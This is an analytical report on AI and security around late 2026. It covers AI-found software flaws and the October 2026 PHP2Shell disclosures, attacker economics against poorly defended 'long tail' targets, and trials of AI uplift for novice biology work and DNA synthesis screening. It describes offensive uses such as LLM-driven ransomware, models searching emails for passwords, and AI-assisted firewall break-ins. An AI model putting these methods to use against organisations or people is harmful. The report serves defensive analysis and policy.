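According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic's program for defenders, Project Glasswing, gave large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview and $100 million in free use. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash. It said that by the launch in April, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fasano and colleagues later reported that participants had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

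That total is the number of flaws found, not the number still open in August. After each flaw was found, somebody had to confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. If maintainers had fixed 90% of the 10,000 by then, 1,000 would have remained, and an attacker may need only one or two.

Early access did not rid Firefox, one of the world's best-maintained programs, of flaws that an open-weight model could exploit. Mythos Preview had examined every major browser by April, but the attacks that Ament and colleagues made on the latest Firefox versions in the autumn relied partly on an unpublished flaw. They reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder, even for someone who has read the patches.

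Defenders also began looking for ways to rule out many flaws at once. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Anthropic's security researchers said in October that they had used *formal verification* on over 100 widely used open-source libraries. In formal verification, programmers write down mathematically what a program must do, then try to prove that it always does so. The researchers said they had found bugs that trillions of ordinary test runs had missed. Like rewriting a program in a safer language, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but it doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

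### The disclosures of October 2026

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, a series of critical flaws in widely used software became public. Some security specialists called the month "Black October". The two that drew the most attention, together known as PHP2Shell, were in the programming language PHP. About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, and PHP's security team rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

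AI helped find the flaws. Sundararajan reports that two security companies used it: Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google-owned Wiz used its own. The Hacker News also credits OpenAI. But a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says a human at Calif decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004. Tom's Hardware reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but hadn't seen it as urgent. So AI's main contribution here was to turn a suspected weakness into a demonstrated attack. Its role in finding the other flaws disclosed that week is less clear.

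Calif found the PHP flaws in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and the fix came out about two months later. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had planned to release the fix on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's account of what went wrong. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' identifying numbers began to circulate online, so the maintainers moved the release forward by a day. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning, the software distributor Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours before the rescheduled release. Attackers could then study the fix while most users could not yet install it.

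Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw within 45 minutes of the disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). Amazon runs decoy servers that record attacks, and one had already logged an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaw.

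Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reviews what happened after each disclosure. Hacktron is a security company.

| Flaw | Fix available | First reported attack or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 17 October |
| Brotli (data compression software) | 21 October | By 26 October |
| Plex (home media server) | Early August | 17 October |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | By 20 October |
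| GitLab, later flaw | 21 October | None reported |
| eMudhra (website certificates) | 17 October | None confirmed |

Fixes reached users fastest where one company controlled every copy of the software. eMudhra issued certificates that prove a website's identity, and a researcher found that some of its secret keys were weak enough to forge. Chrome blocked the eight affected keys within two hours of the report. GitLab, which stores and manages programmers' code, repaired its own hosted service before announcing the later flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10 and had gone unnoticed for 12 years.

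Organisations that ran their own copy of GitLab had to install security fixes themselves. Alpine Linux, a volunteer software project, installed the wrong update for the earlier flaw and then came under attack on 20 and 21 October. Its next update didn't work either, because GitLab applied the fix only in its official packages, which Alpine didn't use. Alpine found no evidence that the attacker had succeeded, but it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

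The Plex attacks are the clearest example of published details helping attackers. Plex released a fix in early August, and no attacks were reported until a researcher published a description of the flaws on 16 October. Within about a day, criminals were using the flaws to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines. Some users still had not updated, more than two months after the fix was released.

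How long an organisation waited for the PHP fix depended on where it got its software. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the maintainers released complete updates for four versions of the language. For three older versions they supplied only the changed code, and distributors had to package it themselves. Products that include PHP also needed their own updates. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 such products. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable, listed 144 as fixed and was still investigating 354. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines reachable from the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Some systems will probably never get the patch.

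About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted break-ins, of which only a handful were confirmed to have succeeded. In the worst known case, attackers took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States and three Asian countries. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the American government. Investigators found signs that the attackers had used AI tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. As a precaution, London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and Australia's cyber security agency took websites offline.

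Break-ins were rare partly because an attacker has to adapt the PHP attack to each kind of server. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted it to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models failed. Two months after GLM-5.3 came out, models that anyone could download apparently still couldn't carry out at least one step in a serious attack. Hacktron expects the gap between frontier and open-weight models to shrink.

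Even 50 break-ins in 2 million attempts would be a success rate of one in 40,000. That rate would rise if open-weight models became able to adapt the attack, and the count leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet.

### Were the warnings about Mythos overstated?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected such a leak to lead to more security incidents, but to accelerate existing trends rather than cause a sudden jump in risk.

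Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but is nervous, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability. But he points out that a working exploit is only one step towards harm. A criminal using the Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. He also takes reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were being brought in to fix things.

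Lambert's evidence is weaker for April than for September. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been fixing flaws with Mythos Preview for about four months. If those repairs worked, the relative-gap view predicts a quiet month after GLM-5.3's release, but the month would also have been quiet if the danger had been exaggerated from the start. The record after August therefore can't show what an open-weight Mythos would have done to software in April, before most of those flaws had fixes.

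One of the people Lambert criticises is Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. He later said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence. It describes skeptics' objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advance in building exploits was real and large, putting it about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch was unsure whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing's participants also spent far more looking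 for them. But The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when the security company XBOW tested it directly.

If the main advance was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them, the head start helped defenders less, because they could have found many of the same flaws with older models and enough money. But a working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves that a flaw is serious. PHP's maintainers had left a known problem open for two years until researchers showed what an attacker could do with it.

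### Hardening in progress, or defenders overrun?

A surge of disclosures could mean defenders are clearing a backlog of old flaws. The GitLab flaw was 12 years old, and researchers had suspected something like PHP2Shell since 2004. Defenders found the PHP flaws and had a fix ready within about two months. If a program contains a limited number of old flaws, each repair leaves fewer for attackers, and disclosures should rise and then fall. Lambert expects the current rise to take a long time to level off. Funding has also grown. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that a two-month audit in 2024 had to skip parts of PHP's code for lack of funds. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for a dedicated security team.

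The same surge could mean that people find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. PHP's core team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware, and it had to rush out its fix after the leaks. On 23 October it disclosed another possible way to take over some PHP servers, and it still had no patch for it at the end of the month. Attackers can also use each new patch to work out how to get into machines whose owners haven't installed it, which cost about $1,000 in the Firefox experiment. Faster discovery would then leave defenders worse off until owners also install patches faster.

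The evidence so far favors the more hopeful reading for browsers and hosted services, whose developers can update millions of users quickly. The Dutch list is much less encouraging about software that other companies build into their products. Few break-ins had been confirmed by early November, which counts against the claim that attackers had overrun defenders by then. But PHP, GitLab and Firefox all still had serious flaws when GLM-5.3 was released, so the limited harm must be due partly to the difficulty of the attacks, not only to repairs.

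Figures on the backlog of unfixed flaws would help decide between the two readings. Anthropic and OpenAI could report each month how many flaws their programs have found, how many the maintainers have confirmed, and how many have a fix that users have installed. If participants find 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 700, the backlog grows by 3,600 a year, even if maintainers have never fixed so many in a month before.

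Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing independent searches of the same program. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all the flaws, which implies a total of 200. The teams know of 140 between them, leaving about 60. If only 4 flaws appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 2,000, and repairing the known flaws would remove less than a tenth of them. The estimate is too low if both teams use similar AI models, which tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

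The age of newly found flaws also matters. If most are in old code, defenders are working through a finite stock of them. If many are in code written this year, programmers are still adding flaws as defenders remove them, and the surge may not end.

To tell whether patches are installed soon enough to matter, researchers need to know when each flaw was first attacked, when half of the affected machines had the patch, and when nearly all of them did. Wiz's figures cover one flaw for one week. The same dates for many flaws would show whether installation is speeding up faster than attacks are.

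GLM-5.3 would also be a good model for the test proposed earlier, which runs one model against targets before and after repairs. Ament and colleagues have already attacked six versions of Firefox. Running the same attack on the versions released since 27 October would show how much Mozilla's latest repair achieved.

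## Who stays exposed after the main targets are hardened?

Browsers update themselves on most people's computers, and large banks employ staff to install patches, but a dental practice with a ten-year-old router may have nobody who knows it needs updating. The practice is part of the *long tail of targets*, the many people, organisations and devices that receive new defenses late or never. An average success rate can hide their exposure. If an attack's success rate falls from 20% to 1%, every target may be safer, or 95% may be immune while the rest are as vulnerable as before.

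### When the last 5% become worth attacking

Suppose a country has a million small businesses, and a certain attack succeeds one time in five against an unprotected business, earning the criminal $200 each time it succeeds. At first no business is protected, but an attempt takes $50 worth of the criminal's time and returns only $40 on average, so criminals who want a profit don't try it. Then 95% of the businesses install a defense that always works, and an AI model cuts the cost of an attempt to $1.

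| | Nobody protected, $50 per attempt | 95% protected, $50 per attempt | 95% protected, $1 per attempt | Attacks on the unprotected 5% only, $1 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success | 20% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Average takings per attempt | $40 | $2 | $2 | $40 |
| Profit per attempt | −$10 | −$48 | $1 | $39 |

The average business is now 20 times less vulnerable, but the attack is profitable for the first time. Attacking every business once would bring in $2 million from 10,000 victims, all of them among the 50,000 businesses without protection.

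A criminal who attacks businesses at random breaks even when the unprotected share equals the cost of an attempt divided by the average takings from an unprotected business. With a cost of $1 and average takings of $40, that share is 2.5%. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the share has to shrink to 0.25% to keep random attacks unprofitable. But if criminals can cheaply tell which businesses are unprotected, shrinking the share doesn't help the businesses that remain unprotected.

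Protecting some targets can also send attackers to others. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2013) studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When someone disclosed a software flaw immediately instead of waiting for a patch, attacks reached slightly more of the clients, but the total number of attacks on them fell slightly. They thought it possible, perhaps likely, that organisations without such a service suffered more attacks as a result, but they couldn't test this because their data covered only the company's clients.

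### Why criminals used to ignore most weak targets

In 2011 about two billion people used the internet. Most ignored most security advice, yet criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, set out to explain why. The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link fits a determined attacker with one victim in mind. A criminal who attacks a crowd also has to pay for all the attempts that fail. In slightly simplified notation, his profit is

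profit = (1 − F) × Σ(qᵢ × Gᵢ) − C(N)

F is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. For each user i, qᵢ is the chance that the attack works and Gᵢ is what it brings in. C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. The attacker's expected gains are summed over everyone attacked, so careful users protect careless ones by making the whole attack unprofitable.

Florêncio and Herley consider people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do so, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one user in a million. If each account holds $100 and a hundred criminals try the same attack, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per user attacked.

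A human criminal could do better by looking for each victim's particular weakness, but he could study only a few people a day. Attacking one person this way therefore took far more effort than attacking one person as part of a mass attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a criminal who spent time on each victim had reason to ignore almost everyone else.

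Cheap AI weakens the assumption that attackers need human labor to give each victim individual attention. Florêncio and Herley considered it impractical for a criminal to search a thousand hijacked Facebook accounts for hints about bank usernames. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model could search half a million emails for passwords and card numbers for about $60 to $100. In the emails of 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron, a model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its findings were correct. An older tool found about 300, with just under 70% accuracy. It cost only $1.50, but model prices have fallen since the study.

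Carlini and colleagues describe two further changes. Extortionists, like phishers before them, have less need to choose between crude mass attacks and tailored ones. A model that reads victims' messages can find material for blackmail, so an attacker can threaten each of a million people with something different. Attackers have also tended to ignore software with few users, because a program with 10,000 users isn't a thousand times easier to break into than one with 10 million. If a model finds the flaws, even a program with few users could be worth attacking. Occasional failures matter little, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only about 10% of its value.

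Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for unlocking them. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used a language model to plan and carry out each attack, at about $0.70 per run in model fees. The average ransom exceeded $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred prominent victims. The paper argues that automation would make smaller victims profitable too, though a laboratory prototype doesn't show that they would pay.

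These changes bring crime closer to the "weakest target" game that *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* introduced, in which attackers hit whoever has invested least in protection. In that game, a careless user gains nothing from her neighbors' precautions.

### The limits on cheap attacks

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that turning access to an account into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit *money mules*, who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two thefts. A gang with 100,000 stolen bank passwords and 500 mules can therefore empty about 1,000 accounts, and using an AI model to steal another 100,000 passwords would not increase the gang's income.

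Finding suitable victims is the other obstacle. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal must succeed once in 20 attempts to break even. Herley calculates that the criminal must find some visible trait that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among everyone else. For comparison, a mammogram is about 14 times more likely to be positive in a woman with cancer than in one without. But if AI cuts the cost of an attempt so far that one success in 1,000 is enough, the trait needs to be only 10 times more common.

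Herley's argument about money applies better to bank theft than to extortion, because a blackmailed victim sends the money herself, often in cryptocurrency, so the criminal needs no mule. His argument about finding victims is weaker when the targets are machines rather than people, because a program can scan the internet for equipment with an exposed login page, while a criminal can't easily see who will fall for a scam.

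AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control traffic into an organisation's network. The break-ins took place in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker scanned for login pages that owners had left open to the internet, then tried common passwords, using commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write much of the code. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in the firewalls, so a patch would not have stopped the break-ins.

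Better defenses did help after that. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against patched software and closed connections, and when a network was well protected, the attacker moved on to an easier one. AWS rates the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. In some networks the attacker copied every user's login details and tried to get into the backup systems, which AWS considers possible preparation for ransomware. AI had clearly made the break-ins easy, but AWS doesn't describe any completed extortion, so the case leaves open whether the money was equally easy to get.

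Attackers who want to cause disruption aren't limited to victims who can pay. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and displayed a political message. The device was reachable from the internet, and American officials said hackers in this campaign probably used default passwords. Staff switched the affected station to manual control.

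### How long old weaknesses last

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm later exploited. The worm struck 59 days later and encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Its operators collected only about $140,000 in ransom, yet in England the worm disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the infected health organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the health service's technology agency had warned them to install the patch.

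The Log4Shell flaw has lasted much longer. It was in Log4j, a free component that records events in Java programs, and whose maintainers were mostly volunteers. The flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. A fix was available almost as soon as the flaw became public in December 2021, but many owners didn't know that products they had bought contained Log4j. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode still found vulnerable versions in about 3% of the applications it examined.

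More recent figures also show that many systems remain unpatched. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known, exploited flaws in their firewalls and similar equipment over a year, taking a median of 32 days. Installation of the PHP fix in October 2026 was similarly quick at first but far from complete.

Some devices will never get a fix. Router makers eventually stop issuing updates, but the routers keep working, so their owners have little reason to replace them. In January 2024 the US Justice Department said that Chinese state hackers had used hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices to hide the source of their traffic. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The owners may not have noticed, because the hackers' real targets were elsewhere.

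### The organisations and people with the fewest defenses

Small organisations usually have fewer layers of defense as well as older equipment. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models how much this matters if AI lets attackers make many different attempts instead of repeating one. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Here N is the number of attempts, n is the number of independent defenses, and p is the chance that each defense fails. Suppose each defense fails 10% of the time. A bank with six defenses faces about a 0.1% chance of a break-in from 1,000 attempts. If attackers make a million attempts, three more defenses bring the bank's risk back to 0.1%. A school with only one defense is almost certain to suffer a break-in whether attackers make 1,000 attempts or a million.

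The difference is just as large if attackers learn from their failures. In this version, an attacker eventually beats every defense unless somebody detects the attack first, so extra defenses only delay the attacker if nobody monitors the network. Lohn considers an organisation with 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The risk that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is under 5%. By the same formula, an organisation with three such defenses would have a risk above 99% from only 100 attackers. The real risks are probably higher, because real defenses tend to fail together, for instance when one stolen password opens several of them.

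Lohn's earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff, yet make up much of a country's critical infrastructure. Small hospitals often keep old computers because an expensive scanner works only with them, and they can't easily shut down to install an update. Schools hold records on thousands of children but may share one technician. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic legal requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

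Volunteer-run software projects such as Alpine Linux have similar limits, and many organisations rely on their software. A large company can often pay someone to fix a faulty update overnight, but a volunteer may have to do it after work.

Software patches don't protect anyone against scams that rely on persuasion, and older people tend to have more savings to lose. Americans over 60 reported $4.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint center in 2024, about $33,000 per complaint, and filed more complaints than any other age group. These figures include only reported crimes, and many of them are not of the kinds that AI makes cheaper to commit.

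Protection also differs between countries. AWS found clusters of compromised firewalls in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa and Southeast Asia, but also in Northern Europe, so national income doesn't fully explain the difference. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Organisations there may be slower to use AI for defense, but criminals can attack them from anywhere.

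Speakers of less common languages used to have some accidental protection from scams, because few foreign criminals could write to them convincingly. Language models have removed much of that protection. Filters and fraud warnings in those languages probably lag behind those in more common ones, since their developers have fewer scams to learn from.

### Which remedies protect people who do nothing?

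A remedy that requires the owner to act will miss many of the people who need it most. The main options differ in who has to act.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Does it protect an owner who does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Software maker | Yes, while the maker supports the product and updates are switched on |
| Secure defaults | Device or software maker | Yes, for new products and for old ones the maker can reconfigure |
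| Protection by internet and cloud providers | Provider | Yes, for attacks that pass through its service |
| Vendor liability | Lawmakers, courts and makers | Indirectly, if the risk of paying damages leads to safer products |
| End-of-life rules | Lawmakers and makers | For a longer period, but not after support ends |
| Subsidised services | Government or company, usually after the owner applies | Rarely |

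Automatic updates could have protected most of WannaCry's victims. But hospitals and factories often switch them off, because an untested update can stop a machine they need.

A secure default protects the owner from the day a device is installed. The AI-assisted campaign would have failed against most of the FortiGate firewalls if, by default, they had kept their login pages off the internet and required a second proof of identity. Since April 2024, British law has banned makers of consumer devices from giving every unit the same easily guessed password. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using its default login protections had 80% fewer account break-ins than its customers overall. Those organisations may have differed in other ways, so the defaults may not account for the whole difference.

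Providers can protect careful and careless customers equally. In Florêncio and Herley's formula, increasing a provider's chance of stopping the fraud from 50% to 90% cuts the criminal's takings by 80%, whatever the users do. They suggest that detecting fraud may be a better investment for a bank than helping customers avoid a break-in. Herley also proposes creating fake accounts that look worth attacking, to waste the criminal's effort. These decoys deter criminals less if an AI model can test each one for a few cents.

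Internet providers can also isolate an infected device. Researchers tested this with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, software that lets criminals use home equipment in attacks. When the provider restricted the customers' internet access until they dealt with the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within two weeks. When nobody contacted the owner, between 58% and 74% of infections still disappeared, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. Emails alone made no measurable difference. The restrictions reached people who ignored emails, but those customers still had to fix the device to get normal service back.

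New EU laws put more responsibility on manufacturers. Under one, makers of products sold from December 2026 can be liable to individuals for certain harms caused by faulty software, including harm from missing security updates. It doesn't let a hospital claim for its own losses, and it exempts free software that volunteers develop outside any business. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. These laws should reduce the number of vulnerable devices as people replace their equipment, but they don't require anyone to update older devices, such as a router sold in 2016.

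Subsidies can help organisations that know they have a problem. In 2024 Microsoft offered small rural hospitals in the United States discounts of up to 75% on security products, along with free security assessments. But a hospital must have someone who can apply, install the products and respond to their warnings. Lohn suggests that AI could give small organisations access to expert defenders they could never hire. That would help most if a provider ran the service for many hospitals or schools at once, since an AI tool that each organisation had to set up itself would depend on a busy technician, just as a patch does.

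Routers that their makers no longer support are the hardest to protect. In the January 2024 operation, the FBI obtained a court order to remove the hackers' software from American routers remotely, but restarting a router could undo the protection and expose it to reinfection. A lasting solution requires replacing the router. An internet provider can send a new one to customers who rent their equipment. If the customer owns the router, the provider can only filter its traffic or disconnect it, and disconnecting it might also cut off a telephone or a medical alarm.

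## Can defenses against biological misuse keep pace?

Protecting people with a vaccine, the closest thing to a patch for the human body, takes much longer than replacing an old router. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes covid-19 on 11 January 2020. It took another 326 days for British regulators to authorise the first vaccine backed by a large trial. Factories then had to produce billions of doses, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

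Defenders also get little practice, because terrorists have rarely tried to use biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and trained scientists, made several attempts in the 1990s and apparently killed nobody that way. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. We can infer little about the odds of success from so few attempts. Even if each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail about one time in 20.

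ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail disastrously if one competent attacker finds a gap.

Natural outbreaks make up for some of the missing experience. Influenza tests hospitals and vaccine makers every winter, and a pandemic tests them much harder every few decades. But natural outbreaks don't test whether a DNA supplier would turn away a dangerous customer.

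### What the trials of AI assistance found

*Uplift* is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

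The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

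After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though they put the probability that it helped at about 86%. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

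Participants who used AI and those who didn't both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is hard to put into words, but a video can show it. Over the eight weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Using AI more didn't predict success at growing cells.

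AI helped far more with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

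Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference in their results can't be due to newer AI. The measures aren't directly comparable, because one counts correct answers and the other counts finished laboratory work. But the results suggest that a model's score on a written biology test is a poor predictor of how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory.

### What the trials imply for newer models

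There appears to be no comparable public trial of models released in 2026. The 2025 trial is still relevant to them, mainly because it measured how difficult the work is without AI, which a better model doesn't change. About 93% of the group without AI failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and most of what they needed. The trial also didn't test setting up a laboratory or obtaining materials, which would stop some people before they started.

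The trial is much weaker evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both groups fell far short. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate from the combined data is more useful because it suggests that mid-2025 models probably didn't raise a novice's chances of success on a typical task much more than 2.6-fold.

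That upper limit may not hold for later models, systems connected to laboratory equipment, people with more practice using AI, or trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice often can't. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier AI.

Most of the models used in the trial were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-5, which participants received only near the end. By January 2026, five months after the trial ended, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 had almost caught up with GPT-5 in general ability. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much a free model could help a novice today, assuming that open-weight models have caught up in biology as well as in general ability. The evidence points to a modest benefit at that level of capability.

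Developers' own findings are more worrying, although they are mostly about what the companies could not rule out. In May 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger security and filters. OpenAI began taking similar precautions that July. The companies publish these judgments in *system cards*, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI again treated the model as highly capable in biology. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that same month, Anthropic kept the existing protections and concluded that the model fell short of the company's next danger level, though with less confidence than it wanted.

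These conclusions rest partly on written tests, which seem to overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory. The companies also have a reason to err on the side of caution, because a trial that would settle the question takes months, and a company may release a new model before it ends. The research organisation SecureBio has assessed the biological and chemical section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in what it calls the first external review of its kind (linked in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*).

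*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) treated the Claude Opus 4 announcement as a sign that freely downloadable models with the same ability would soon follow. Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, expected other developers to match Anthropic within months, some of them without its safeguards and outside American jurisdiction. He allowed that Anthropic might have overestimated the risk, or that obtaining laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than people believed, but he didn't think it was safe to rely on either.

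### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence to a manufacturer. *Synthesis screening* means checking those orders before filling them. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company investigates who the customer is and what the DNA is for, then decides whether to make it. The company can also verify customers whose sequences look harmless.

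Researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, an early warning of possible misuse, but rules came late. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed software for screening DNA orders in the mid-2000s, which companies could use voluntarily. Many of the larger companies now follow a common protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

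In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, calls for the government to regulate the industry. He explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A company that doesn't screen can therefore take business from one that does. Unlike British banks once they had to refund fraud victims, a careless DNA company bears almost none of the harm that its customers might cause.

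The United States has moved furthest towards enforcement. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made supplier screening a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

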